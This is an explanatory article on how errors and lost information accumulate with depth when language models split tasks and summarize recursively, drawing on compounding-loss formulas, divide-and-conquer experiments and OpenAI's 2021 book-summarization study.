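# How Errors Accumulate with Depth When Language Models Split Tasks and Summarize Recursively

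## Task trees, levels and sub-answers

Recursive task decomposition is a way to use a language model on a job too large for one pass. The model, or a program around it, splits the job into parts, answers them separately and combines the answers. If a part is still too large, it splits that part again. Summarizing a long book is the standard example. Each combining step uses the output of earlier steps rather than the source, so a mistake or omission in an early step can carry through to the final answer.

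Tasks are split because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. This limit is called the context window and is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The GPT-3 models trained to summarize novels in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) had a window of 2,048 tokens, or a few pages. Windows are now several hundred times larger. Claude Fable 5.2 takes 1 million tokens, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*, and OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a limit of 1,050,000, of which at most 922,000 can be input. Most novels fit easily, but Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*, at around 1.25 million words, would not fit even at one token per word.

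A model can handle a text poorly even when the text fits in its context window. In *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked several 2024 models to look up one entry in lists of up to 128,000 tokens, and most became less accurate as the list grew. There are therefore two reasons to split a text: it may exceed the window, or its length may reduce accuracy, which can happen well below the window's limit.

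In hierarchical merging, a program cuts a book into chunks, the model summarizes each chunk, and the program joins neighboring summaries into a new text for the model to summarize, repeating the process until one summary is left. Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books*, a short note on an online demonstration, gives the figures for *Romeo and Juliet*. The play's 25,433 words became 72 summaries totaling 5,809 words, then 7 summaries totaling 692 words, then a single summary of 116 words. Each step shortened the text by a factor of between four and nine, and the three steps together shortened it by a factor of about 219.

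### A tree of nine chunks

As a smaller example, suppose a book has nine chunks, c1 to c9, and the model can merge three summaries at a time.

```
height 2                        F
                 _______________|_______________
                |               |               |
height 1        M1              M2              M3
             ___|___         ___|___         ___|___
            |   |   |       |   |   |       |   |   |
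height 0    L1  L2  L3      L4  L5  L6      L7  L8  L9

source      c1  c2  c3      c4  c5  c6      c7  c8  c9
```

The whole structure is a task tree. L1 to L9 are leaf tasks, which work directly on the source text. M1, M2, M3 and F are composition tasks, which combine the answers to other tasks into one answer. A sub-answer is the output that a task passes up to the composition task above it. For example, L5 passes a sub-answer to M2, and M2 passes one to F. The output of F is the final answer.

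The height of a node is the number of levels from the leaves below it up to the node, so leaf tasks have height 0 and F has height 2. Tree depth is the number of composition levels from the leaf tasks to the final answer, which here is also 2. Wu and colleagues instead count depth down from the top, so in their terms F has depth 0 and the leaf tasks have depth 2. In systems where a model can call itself, depth refers to levels of self-calls. Designers of these systems set a maximum recursion depth, and a run may use fewer levels or none.

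An event in chunk 5 goes through three rounds of writing, at L5, M2 and F, before it reaches the reader, and only L5 has the chunk itself as input.

Trees stay shallow even for very long sources. If every composition task takes b sub-answers, a tree of depth d covers b^d chunks. With three sub-answers per merge, two levels cover 9 chunks and three cover 27. With ten per merge, three levels cover a thousand chunks, and a source ten times as long needs only one more level. The main alternative is incremental updating, in which the model reads the chunks in order and rewrites one running summary after each. For nine chunks, this rewrites the material from chunk 1 eight times, compared with twice in a tree with three sub-answers per merge. Wider merges make the tree shallower, but they also give the model more sub-answers to keep track of in each composition task, and it is not obvious in advance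 whether the added depth or the added width does more harm.

### Decompose and respond

Wu and colleagues describe a procedure with two operations. Decomposing a task means asking for the answer to a simpler one, and responding means answering the task using any sub-answers already returned (a leaf task has none). The program starts with the whole job and an empty list of sub-answers. If it decomposes, it names one subtask, runs the same procedure on it, adds the result to the list and returns to the original job to choose again between decomposing and responding. If it responds, the answer goes to the task that requested it. On the nine-chunk tree, F first needs M1, which needs L1, L2 and L3, so the program completes L1, L2, L3, M1, then L4, and so on, with F last. Because the program requests one subtask at a time, a later subtask can use an earlier answer.

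A system that splits tasks needs a way to decide when to split them and into what parts. For books, Wu and colleagues used a fixed rule. If the text is short enough, the model summarizes it; if it is longer, a program cuts it into parts of similar length and asks for a summary of each. With such a rule, the model only has to learn to respond, and every node in the tree is nearly the same kind of task. But a rule based on length doesn't consider which passages belong together. Their program tried to cut at chapter breaks and similar boundaries, but it was not guaranteed to find one.

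Alternatively, the model can choose the subtasks itself. In the same paper's example of a research report on climate policy, a first subtask might be to list the most promising interventions, and a later one to find out how effective it is to reduce food waste. A rule based on text length could not produce that second subtask. Xu and colleagues built a more limited version, in which a "planner" model decides how many chunks to make and writes the instructions for the models that process them and for the one that merges the results.

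One of their examples, finding the second-smallest number in a long list, shows why the instructions matter. Suppose one chunk holds 3, 8 and 9 and another holds 4, 5 and 7, so the answer is 4. If each subtask repeats the original question, the sub-answers are 8 and 5. These are correct for their chunks but useless for the merge, because 4 has been dropped. The planner has to tell each subtask to return the *two* smallest numbers in its chunk, so that the merge has 3, 8, 4 and 5 to work with.

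A split chosen by the model can fit the task better than one set by a fixed rule, but the model can also choose badly. Letting the model choose also makes the effect of depth harder to study. Under a fixed rule, the tree is known before the run starts, but when the model chooses, harder problems may well get deeper trees. Low accuracy in deep trees might then reflect the difficulty of the problems more than the depth.

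### Why alignment researchers study task trees

Developers train models on human judgments, but people cannot judge work they cannot follow, such as a plan for a city's whole transit system. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, took up task trees to address this problem. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification. A person breaks a hard question into subquestions, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer in one step, and the next round starts from this better model. After many rounds the model should approximate a very large tree of people working together, although nobody ever runs that tree in full. Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems, such as finding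 the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-coded algorithm in place of the person. They note that these tests therefore don't show whether people can break up real work. The model was slightly less accurate on questions one level up, because each needed several correct sub-answers at once.

The nonprofit Ought studied the human side of the same idea under the name factored cognition. Ought's *Factored Cognition* sets out a thought experiment in which you have 15 minutes for a question but can hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, who also have 15 minutes each and may have 100 assistants of their own. In the scheme that Ought (2018) presented in a talk, every participant works in an isolated workspace and knows only the question and the sub-answers that come back. This is attractive for safety because any bad outcome would have to arise through a series of steps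 that people had endorsed. A later note to the talk more cautiously describes factored cognition as a research question about whether complex thinking can be divided like this, and "not an approach to alignment on its own". Loss between levels limits how far this kind of supervision can reach. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) lists as an advantage that people can check a book summary against summaries of the parts, without reading the book. This saves hours, but a checker who reads only the summaries cannot see what the lower ones left out, and will approve a merge that faithfully repeats their mistakes. If much goes missing at each level, a deeper tree covers more material but does not increase the range of work that people can vouch for.

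### Four kinds of loss

Several kinds of error can occur in a task tree, and they need different remedies. Suppose the nine-chunk book is a mystery. The gardener borrows a key in chunk 2, and the reader learns in chunk 8 that the thief used it. The final summary can get this wrong in four ways.

L2 may write that the cook borrowed the key, although the passage plainly shows the gardener borrowing it. This is a wrong sub-answer. The people who rated summaries for Wu and colleagues often found this sort of mistake, in which the model credited one character with what another had done. A better model or a second look at the same passage should help.

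Or L2 may describe the dinner party in chunk 2 and leave out the key. Every sentence would be true, and summaries have to leave out most of their source, so a rater who looked only at chunk 2 might give it full marks. Such omissions can add up. Wu and colleagues describe a novel in which small details build up a sense of love or resentment. Each detail is too minor for a chapter summary, but together they form one of the book's main themes. That theme is lost even though no one could point to a mistake in any leaf task.

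In the third case, L2 never received the context it needed. For example, chunk 1 might end with the gardener's name while chunk 2 has only "he". Wu and colleagues give a real example from *Pride and Prejudice*, where someone asks the main character for her hand. The chapter makes it clear that he wants a dance, but the leaf task had only the passage, and the model wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". This is a false statement, like the one about the cook and the key, but here a more careful reading of the same passage would not have shown what he meant. Sending more context with the task helps. Wu and colleagues added the summaries of earlier passages to each task, while Ought proposed pointers, references that let a participant open a long document without having to receive all of it. Neither fully deals with a clue whose importance only becomes clear six chunks later. I would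 say the second-smallest number is the purest case of missing context, because the subtask had all the data in its chunk but no information about what the answer was for.

Finally, a composition task may misuse a correct sub-answer. For example, L2 may correctly report that the gardener borrowed the key, but M1 may write that the cook had it when joining this to a summary about the cook. Wu and colleagues suspected that joining summaries made the confusion between characters worse. Misuse is hard to distinguish from omission when a merge simply drops a fact. Dropping it is an omission in a summary with a length limit, but misuse where the final answer depends on the sub-answer, as in a sum.

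From the final answer alone, these cases can look identical. One way to tell them apart is to replace parts of the tree with ideal versions and see how much the score improves. Xu and colleagues define their terms in this way for a tree with a single merge. Let S be the score of an answer and y* the correct answer. Let a* be the best sub-answers possible given the chunks and the length limit, and â the ones the model actually produced. Let h be the merging step in use and h* the best possible one. Then:

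```
S(h(â))     S(h*(a*))     S(h(a*))      S(h(â))
-------  =  ---------  x  ---------  x  --------
 S(y*)        S(y*)       S(h*(a*))     S(h(a*))
```

The middle terms cancel, so the equation holds by definition. The first ratio on the right is the share of the score that remains when every step is as good as it can be, and it falls when subtasks lack context or have no room for an important detail. The second ratio falls when the merge misuses good sub-answers. The third falls when the sub-answers are wrong or leave out something they had room for, but it can miss such errors because a merge that ignores an input also hides any mistake in it.

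Xu and colleagues could not measure the three ratios directly, so they relied on indirect signs, such as how scores changed with chunk size. On texts of 128,000 tokens, splitting matched or beat the strongest single pass on five of their six tasks. The exception was naming a masked speaker in a long script, where the clues are scattered across many scenes.

A single pass over a long source also loses information, so the fair comparison for a tree is the direct baseline, the same task done in one step from the full source. The first question is whether errors and lost context grow with tree depth, and whether they grow as fast as predicted by compounding-loss models, which multiply the chances of success at each step or level. The second question is which sub-answers the model most often failed to use correctly when a composition task had the ones it needed.

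## What compounding-loss models predict

The simplest compounding-loss model treats a task tree as a list of tasks that must all go right. Suppose each task goes wrong with probability e, whatever happens in the others. Two tasks then both succeed with probability (1 − e)², and for a tree of N tasks:

```
P(every node correct) = (1 - e)^N
```

A book of 200 chunks, with merges of up to ten summaries each, needs 200 leaf tasks, 20 merges at height 1, 2 at height 2 and a final one, for a total of 223 tasks at a tree depth of 3. If each task goes wrong 1% of the time, the formula gives a probability of 0.99^223, or about 0.106, that the whole tree is free of error. For half of such trees to be free of error, the error rate per task would have to fall to about 0.3%.

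The same formula underlies a well-known argument that language models must fail on long outputs. A model writes one token at a time, so if each token has an independent chance e of being wrong beyond repair, the chance of a fully correct output shrinks exponentially with its length. That chance halves about every 70 tokens at a 1% error rate, and about every 700 at 0.1%. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, traces the most-cited version of the argument to a 2022 paper by Yann LeCun. Miranda accepts the algebra but doubts that real systems meet the argument's assumptions, especially when a program checks the output and the model can try again.

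The equation also implies that small gains in step accuracy can greatly extend the length of task a model can manage. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve it for length: a model with step accuracy p can complete about ln(s)/ln(p) steps before its chance of success drops to s. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% therefore makes the manageable task about ten times longer.

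### The survival of one fact

A summary with a mistake in it can still be a good summary, so a reader may care less about a perfect tree than about whether a particular fact comes through. In a tree of depth d, a fact passes through one leaf task and d merges:

```
P(one fact survives) = (1 - e)^(d + 1)
```

In the 200-chunk book, a given fact passes through four tasks, so its chance of reaching the final summary is 0.99^4, or about 96%. This is true even though nine trees in ten contain a mistake somewhere, because the average tree has only two or three faulty tasks, and 219 of its 223 tasks don't involve that fact.

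The two formulas define e differently. In the first, it is the chance that a task produces any mistake, and in the second, the chance that it loses or distorts a particular fact. A merge that handles fifty facts could easily have a 1% error rate for each fact and a much higher chance of making some mistake. Using 1% for both makes the formulas easy to compare, but a measured error rate applies to only one of them.

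The formula depends on the job. A long sum needs every node to be right, while a question about a book may need only a handful of facts. For a question that needs c facts, *H-Mem+* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on long-term memory for chatbots, shows that the chance of having all of them is at most the chance of having the least likely one. It equals the product of the separate chances if the losses are independent. In a tree, losses usually aren't independent, because paths join near the top. For ten facts from ten separate branches, the paths contain 40 tasks in total but only 23 different ones. If a faulty task ruins everything that passes through it, all ten facts survive 79% of the time, compared with 67% if losses were independent.

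Repetition also helps: if a fact appears in two chunks whose paths meet only at the final merge, its chance of survival rises from 96% to about 99%. By this reasoning, a clue mentioned once is much more likely to be lost than the hero's name, which recurs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) cites a related experiment in which researchers introduced faults into the messages between AI agents. Agents in a flat network still completed 53% of their tasks because the evidence had another route, while agents in a chain or a hierarchy completed about 3%.

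### Trees compared with chains

Trees have a big theoretical advantage over incremental updating in path survival. Path length in a balanced tree grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, while the first chunk's path in incremental updating grows in direct proportion to it. The table assumes a 1% loss per task and up to ten summaries per merge.

| Chunks | Tasks on a path in the tree | Survival in the tree | Tasks for a first-chunk fact in updating | Survival in updating |
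| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 3 | 97% | 20 | 82% |
| 200 | 4 | 96% | 200 | 13% |
| 2,000 | 5 | 95% | 2,000 | about 2 in a billion |

With updating, facts from the first chunk are the least likely to survive. A fact from the last of 200 chunks passes through only one task and survives 99% of the time, while the average survival rate over the whole book is 43%. The model therefore predicts that the summary will preserve many more facts from the end of the book than from the beginning.

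The two methods probably don't lose the same amount per task, though. An update can leave most of the running summary unchanged, whereas each step in the *Romeo and Juliet* example shortened the text by a factor of four or more. With 200 chunks, a tree could lose 19% of the facts in each of its four tasks before it did worse than the average for updating with a 1% loss per task. The formulas can't show whether real merges lose less than that, so it has to be measured.

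### Independence and equal error rates

All of these calculations assume that errors are independent, that every task has the same error rate and that later tasks never repair anything.

Errors probably cluster, if only because some books are harder than others. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on half the books and has a 2% error rate on the other half. The average error rate is still 1%, but about 50% of trees are now free of error instead of 10%, so the every-node formula is far too pessimistic. The path formula is still nearly right, because path survival stays close to 96%. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves more generally that success over n steps is at least (1 − e)^n if the error rate never exceeds e, whatever happened in earlier steps. The formula is therefore a worst case only if e is the highest error rate, not the average.

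The error rate can also rise during a task. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But by turn 15, even the best model in that test, Qwen3-32B, was still error-free in fewer than half its runs. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, the share of error-free runs would not have fallen below half until turn 69.

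To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier answers in the conversation with ones they had written. Accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat lower than at the start even when all the earlier answers were correct, and it fell further as they put in more wrong ones. They call this further drop self-conditioning, because a model makes more mistakes when its own earlier mistakes are in the context. Larger models lost less accuracy from length, but not from the earlier mistakes. Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

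Self-conditioning begins only after a first error, so it can't change the chance of an error-free run, but it does affect how much goes wrong after that error. It should affect a task tree less than a long conversation, because each leaf task starts without a history. But a merge step takes earlier outputs as input, and in incremental updating the model reads its own previous summary at every step. A test with running totals doesn't show how much self-conditioning matters for prose.

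As for equal error rates, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that most tokens are easy and that a few "key" tokens carry most of the risk. They split the formula in two, with k key tokens out of n:

```
P(correct) = (1 - e_key)^k * (1 - e_non)^(n - k)
```

Unequal error rates alone barely change the share of trees that are free of error. Suppose 20 of the 223 tasks have an error rate of 5% and the rest 0.1%. Then 29% of trees are free of error, compared with 30% if every task had the same average rate. The gentler decay that Arbuzov and colleagues predict comes from a further hypothesis, that k grows more slowly than n. They cite a finding that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context, but if that share stayed fixed as texts got longer, the decay would still be exponential. They acknowledge that they argued for their curves but did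 not fit them to data.

In a tree, the number of tasks that affect a given fact grows with the logarithm of the text's length, so path survival falls as a power of that length rather than exponentially. With ten summaries per merge and a 1% loss per task, the exponent is about −0.004, so survival is nearly flat.

Unequal rates matter more when they differ by level. If three of the four tasks on a path lose 1% each and the final merge loses 20%, survival is 78%, and almost all of the loss comes from the merge. So when a deeper tree loses more than a shallower one, the cause may be the extra level or a harder kind of task that the deeper tree happened to include. The kind of task can make a large difference. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), extra blocks of text did far more harm to a counter that the model carried forward than to its local work at each step.

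### Adding repair

Now let a later task correct an error with probability r. If x is the share of facts that are wrong at one level, the share at the next is:

```
x_next = x * (1 - r) + (1 - x) * e
```

The first term is old errors that survive and the second is new ones. The share of wrong facts stops changing when repairs remove errors as fast as new ones appear, at x = e/(e + r). With e = 5% and r = 45%, the share is 5% after one level, then 7.5%, 8.75% and 9.4% after the next three, and it levels off at 10%. Without repair, 40% of the facts would be wrong after ten levels. After only four levels, the share is 9.4% with repair and 18.5% without it, so a shallow tree gains less from repair than a long chain does.

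Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived an equivalent equation for a model that keeps revising its answer to a question. They measured how often right answers stayed right and wrong ones became right in a single round, and used these rates to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions were close for eight models on eight datasets. In a test with Llama 3 8B, they varied the initial accuracy from 0% to 100%, and accuracy converged to the same value each time.

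That last result shows why the equation doesn't apply directly to summaries. Taken literally, it means that in a deep enough tree, the quality of the leaf tasks doesn't affect the final answer. This is possible when the model gets the question again in every round, as it did for Yang and colleagues. But a merge doesn't get the original chunk, so it can correct a statement only if another sub-answer contradicts it or the model learned the book in training. In the mystery with nine chunks, L2 may contain the false statement that the cook borrowed the key, while L8 correctly mentions the gardener's key. Only F receives both accounts, and it can fix the mistake only if M1 and M3 both kept the detail. If every leaf omits the key, r is essentially zero.

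A more realistic model would use different repair rates for different errors. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) does this for agents that write commands, with one rate for errors that make a command fail and another for errors that go through silently. Wang and colleagues instead add a state of permanent failure. In their illustration, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error at each step, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. Raising the repair rate from 0 to 25% per step increases the share of runs that survive 100 steps from about 0.1 to about 0.6. Repair greatly slows the loss in this version, but the loss never levels off. A fact that has vanished from every summary is much like a run that has failed permanently.

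Some evidence suggests that agents miss chances to repair errors even when they have the information to do so. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Sampling only failed runs makes repair look rarer than it is, because it excludes runs in which an agent fixed its mistake and went on to succeed.

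Designers can also add steps that repair errors. *Cognitive Cells* (2026) applies John von Neumann's method for making a reliable machine from unreliable parts by restoring the signal at intervals. The error then stays bounded however long the chain is, as long as each restoring step makes fewer errors than have built up since the last one. One way to restore the signal is to vote among several answers to the same subtask.

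### How much a hierarchy can retain

Under the data processing inequality, a rule from information theory, processing a text cannot add information about anything beyond what the text already contains. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, uses this rule to show that no model, whatever its size, can produce more information about the correct answer than its input holds. Only more context, such as retrieved documents, raises that limit. A merge that works only from summaries therefore can't produce more information about the answer than those summaries contain.

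Zeng and colleagues put numbers on one kind of loss in a hierarchy. Choose one of N stored episodes at random and note only which group it belongs to at some higher level. How much does that reveal about which episode it was? They define retention as the share of the original information that is left. For a balanced tree with k children per node and episodes that are all equally likely, the loss after m levels is:

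```
1 - retention >= m * log(k) / log(N)
```

With 1,000 episodes in groups of ten, each level removes at least a third of the original information about which episode is meant. One level up, you know only which group of ten the episode is in, and two levels up, only which group of a hundred. At the top, a single node covers all 1,000 episodes, so none of that information is left.

The bound applies to the episode's address, not its content, so it does not prove that deep summaries become worthless. A final summary could mention the most important event in all 1,000 episodes and still have a retention of zero by this measure. Zeng and colleagues say that their results do not limit the meaning a summary can hold. The results would extend to content only if the summaries formed a Markov chain, in which each level depends on the source only through the level below. The researchers warn that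 separate prompts from the original record do not guarantee such a chain. If a system writes its chapter summaries and its book summary from the same source text, the book summary can contain a fact that the chapter summaries left out.

Plain hierarchical merging comes closer to meeting the condition, because each merge receives only the summaries below it. But a model trained on a famous novel can still restore a detail that the summaries left out. So in practice the strict limit applies best to texts outside the model's training data, in systems that never return to the source.

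### Why splitting can still lower total error

The calculations so far count only what a tree loses. Xu and colleagues tried to put the losses of a tree and of a single pass on one scale. Each of their three ratios reflects one kind of loss: task noise from the split, aggregator noise from the merge, and model noise from faulty sub-answers. Taking the negative logarithm of each ratio turns their product into a sum. If the ratios are 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8, the system keeps 68% of the ideal score, and the three losses are 0.05, 0.11 and 0.22. Model noise is the largest loss in this example, so the sub-answers are the first thing to improve.

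Whether splitting helps depends on how fast the loss grows with input length. Suppose it grows with the square of the length. A chunk one tenth as long then has one hundredth of the loss, and ten such chunks together have one tenth of the original loss. Splitting helps if merging and missing context add back less than the nine tenths it removes. If the loss grew in proportion to length, the chunks together would have as much loss as the original input, and if it grew more slowly, they would have more.

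Xu and colleagues state this as a proposition. If the loss of a single pass grows faster than linearly, and the loss per chunk (including the loss from merging) stays below some constant, then the split system must have the lower loss beyond a certain length. The result follows almost directly from the assumptions, so the evidence for those assumptions matters more than the proof. Because these losses are logarithms, a loss that grows linearly with the number of chunks means a score that shrinks exponentially, as in (1 − e)^N. The split system's errors can therefore still compound, even at lengths where it outperforms a single pass.

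Their measurements partly support the first assumption. On the lookup task, Llama 3.1 70B scored perfectly up to 32,000 tokens, then 0.91 at 64,000 and 0.15 at 128,000. If loss is the negative logarithm of the score, that last doubling in length multiplied it by 20. GPT-4o mini fell from 0.86 to 0.60 over the same doubling, a factor of 3.4. On a harder task, finding a number of a given rank in a long list, the factors were 2.6 for Llama and 2.2 for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o fell from 0.54 to 0.33 on that task, a factor of 1.8, which is less than the factor of 2 that linear growth would give. It made no errors on the lookup task at any length. Faster-than-linear growth therefore seems to start at a length that depends on the model and the task.

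The next table compares a single pass over 128,000 tokens with the best result from splitting the same input into chunks of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. The scores measure accuracy, except for open questions and summaries, where they measure overlap with a reference answer.

| Task | GPT-4o mini, single pass | GPT-4o mini, best split | Llama 3.1 70B, single pass | Llama 3.1 70B, best split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
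| Look up an entry | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Find a number by rank | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| Open questions | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Summary | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Name a masked speaker | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

On the number task, both weaker models did better with splitting than GPT-4o did in a single pass. Choosing the best chunk size after seeing the scores makes splitting look slightly better than it is. However, when Xu and colleagues chose the size using only five sample documents, they matched the best score in four of six cases on open questions and summaries.

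Very small chunks did badly on some tasks. With chunks of 1,000 tokens, Llama scored 0.15 on multiple-choice questions and GPT-4o mini scored 0.08 on summaries, both lower than in a single pass. At that size, each leaf task has little context and the merge has to combine about 128 sub-answers, and either could be the cause. Letting neighboring chunks overlap by 1,000 tokens didn't help much. With chunks of 16,000 tokens, Llama's score on open questions fell from 0.63 to 0.54 with the overlap, and its score on masked speakers stayed at 0.07.

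All of these trees had a single merge. A second level would add another merging loss to the sum, but each merge would combine fewer sub-answers. Xu and colleagues did not test whether the smaller merges would make up for the added loss.

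## OpenAI's 2021 experiment: summarizing books by summarizing summaries

Before 2021, researchers had tried task trees on toy problems, as Christiano and colleagues did, or had split real questions only once. Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 to summarize whole novels through trees that usually had three levels of merging. GPT-3 could read only a few pages at a time, so their results are a poor guide to how much a current model would lose. But they ran into most of the problems that later researchers have faced with task trees.

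The team wanted a way to supervise work that takes people too long to judge directly. A labeler needed more than 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarize it, over 50 times as long as a single task in the tree. The team estimated that in the time needed to collect 100,000 labels on tree tasks, labelers could have summarized at most 2,000 books. They thought training a model to summarize a book in one step was probably infeasible, and they didn't try it. The experiment therefore shows how far the tree's summaries fell short of human ones, but not whether a single pass would have done better.

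### From 200 passages to one summary

A program cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens, which gave about 200 leaf tasks for an average book. The model summarized each passage in at most 128 tokens. At height 1, it merged 10 to 13 of these summaries into one of at most 192 tokens, and a book had about 20 such tasks. Higher up, it merged two to eight summaries at a time into one of up to 384 tokens, though most were closer to 192. Trees typically reached height 3 and occasionally 4 or more. The typical tree is very close to the 223-task tree used in the calculations above.

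Wu and colleagues aimed to shorten the text by a factor of five to ten at each step, though usually by less at the top level. A book of two hundred 600-token passages has 120,000 tokens, so a final summary of at most 384 tokens is at least 300 times shorter.

Each task included as many summaries of earlier passages, all from the same depth, as would fit in the model's 2,048-token window. A leaf task with 600 tokens of text and 128 reserved for the answer left about 1,320 tokens, enough for ten full-length summaries, which covered only about a twentieth of the book. Wu and colleagues also tried including the earlier text itself, but this worked less well because the window was too small for the model to use it.

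Because of these extra inputs, the structure is not strictly a tree. If one leaf summary gives a character the wrong name, the next leaf task may copy the error, and so may the one after that. The path formula counts four tasks between a passage and the final summary, but other leaf tasks can also affect whether the final summary gets a fact right.

### What the labelers rewarded

Labelers first wrote summaries for the model to imitate, a method called behavioral cloning. Wu and colleagues then followed an approach that OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes for short posts. A person picks the better of two summaries, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the summarizer to score well with the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Wu and colleagues used a single summarizer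 at every height because it had performed better in early trials than separate models for leaves and merges.

The labelers' guidelines listed coverage, accuracy, coherence and abstraction as criteria. Abstraction, which applied mainly to the higher levels, meant describing larger arcs and themes instead of listing events. Labelers also had to allow for length, judging a 100-token summary by how well it used 100 tokens.

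Labelers judged each summary only against its direct input, which was a passage of the book for a leaf task and a set of other summaries for a merge. When judging a merge, they were not supposed to consider whether the input summaries were true to the book. Each task was also a separate training episode, with no reward passed from one task to another and no direct reward for a good summary of the whole book. The model therefore got no extra reward when a leaf summary kept a clue that a later merge would need, and no penalty when a merge repeated a false statement from the summaries below it.

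### Ratings on 40 new books

To test the system, Wu and colleagues took the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the readers' site Goodreads. All were too new to be in GPT-3's training data. Two labelers read each book, and each wrote a summary. They then rated the models' summaries, and each other's, from 1 to 7. The models had either 6 billion or 175 billion parameters, and each size had three versions, trained with behavioral cloning on the whole tree, reinforcement learning on the whole tree, or reinforcement learning on a small part of it. Every version wrote three summaries per book. When the labelers compared model summaries with each other, they agreed nearly 80% of the time.

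The best large model earned a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15%. The average human summary got about a 6, according to OpenAI. Most of the model's summaries were clearly worse than the average human summary, and many read like lists of events.

The six nonfiction books among the 40 had the 1st, 2nd, 4th, 5th, 7th and 11th highest average ratings. Most trees had the same height, so depth probably doesn't explain this pattern. It fits the earlier point that errors cluster by book, and it means that comparing deep and shallow trees across different books could easily mislead. The final summaries also changed significantly when the program randomly moved the boundaries between passages, even though the book and the model stayed the same.

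### Did errors accumulate at each level?

Summaries of whole books scored much lower than the outputs of any individual kind of task in the tree. Wu and colleagues called this unsurprising, "since the errors accumulated at each depth" all count in the score for the full book. They also write that errors at lower levels compound at each merge and lead to large errors at the top. Such compounding is plausible, and people often cite the experiment as evidence for it, but the comparison of scores doesn't establish it because the two kinds of score use different standards.

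A labeler who judges a book's final summary as an individual task compares it with the handful of summaries it was made from, while a labeler who has read the book compares it with the book. The second score will be lower if the input summaries were wrong or incomplete, but it doesn't show where they went wrong. If 60% of the important facts reach the final summary, each of the four steps may have lost 12% of what it received, or the leaf tasks may have lost 40% and the merges nothing. The score would be the same in both cases, but another level of merging would lose more facts only in the first.

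The gap could appear even in a leaf summary, before any merging. A labeler who saw only the passage from *Pride and Prejudice* might accept the mistaken "her hand in marriage" and score the summary well, but someone who had read the chapter would reject it and score the summary badly.

The labelers who read the whole book were probably also stricter, because they had spent more than 12 hours with it and had written their own summary. The labelers for individual tasks spent a few minutes on each and may have missed many flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by an overlapping team, labelers pointed out about 50% more flaws in summaries of short texts when a model suggested criticisms. Some of the extra flaws were trivial, but if the labelers in the book experiment overlooked as much, the scores for individual tasks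 were too high.

Compression may also explain the shortfall. Even a careful writer must leave out almost everything to reduce a book to 200 words, however many steps it takes. Only experiments that vary the number of steps and the amount of compression separately can distinguish their effects. Compression can't explain the whole shortfall, though, because people's short summaries of the same books scored about 6.

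Wu and colleagues did not run either of two cleaner tests. They could have rated summaries at every height against the part of the book they covered, and measured the loss at each level as the difference between one height and the next. They could also have summarized the same book with trees of different depths.

### Questions answered from the last two levels

Their question-answering tests come closer to measuring the loss at a single level. NarrativeQA is a set of questions and answers about books and film scripts. Wu and colleagues had a separate model, UnifiedQA, answer the questions using only the final summary or only the summaries from one level below, joined together. The scores measure how much its answers overlap with reference answers.

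| Summarizer and text supplied | ROUGE-L | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | METEOR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 175 billion parameters, one level below the top | 21.03 | 21.82 | 3.87 | 10.52 |
| 175 billion parameters, final summary | 18.47 | 20.29 | 3.16 | 9.04 |
| 6 billion parameters, one level below the top | 17.01 | 19.09 | 2.75 | 8.53 |

The last merge lowered the ROUGE-L score by 2.56 points, or 12%. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Scores on the other measures fell by 7% to 18%. Switching from the large summarizer to the small one lowered ROUGE-L more, by 4.02 points.

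So the final summary was less useful for answering questions than the summaries it came from, but it was also much shorter. The paper doesn't give lengths for these texts, but on BookSum, another collection of books, the joined summaries from one level below the top averaged 719 tokens, while a final summary usually had closer to 200. A text three times as long will contain answers to more questions even if the merge makes no mistakes, so the test can't show whether the model dropped a fact for lack of room or garbled it.

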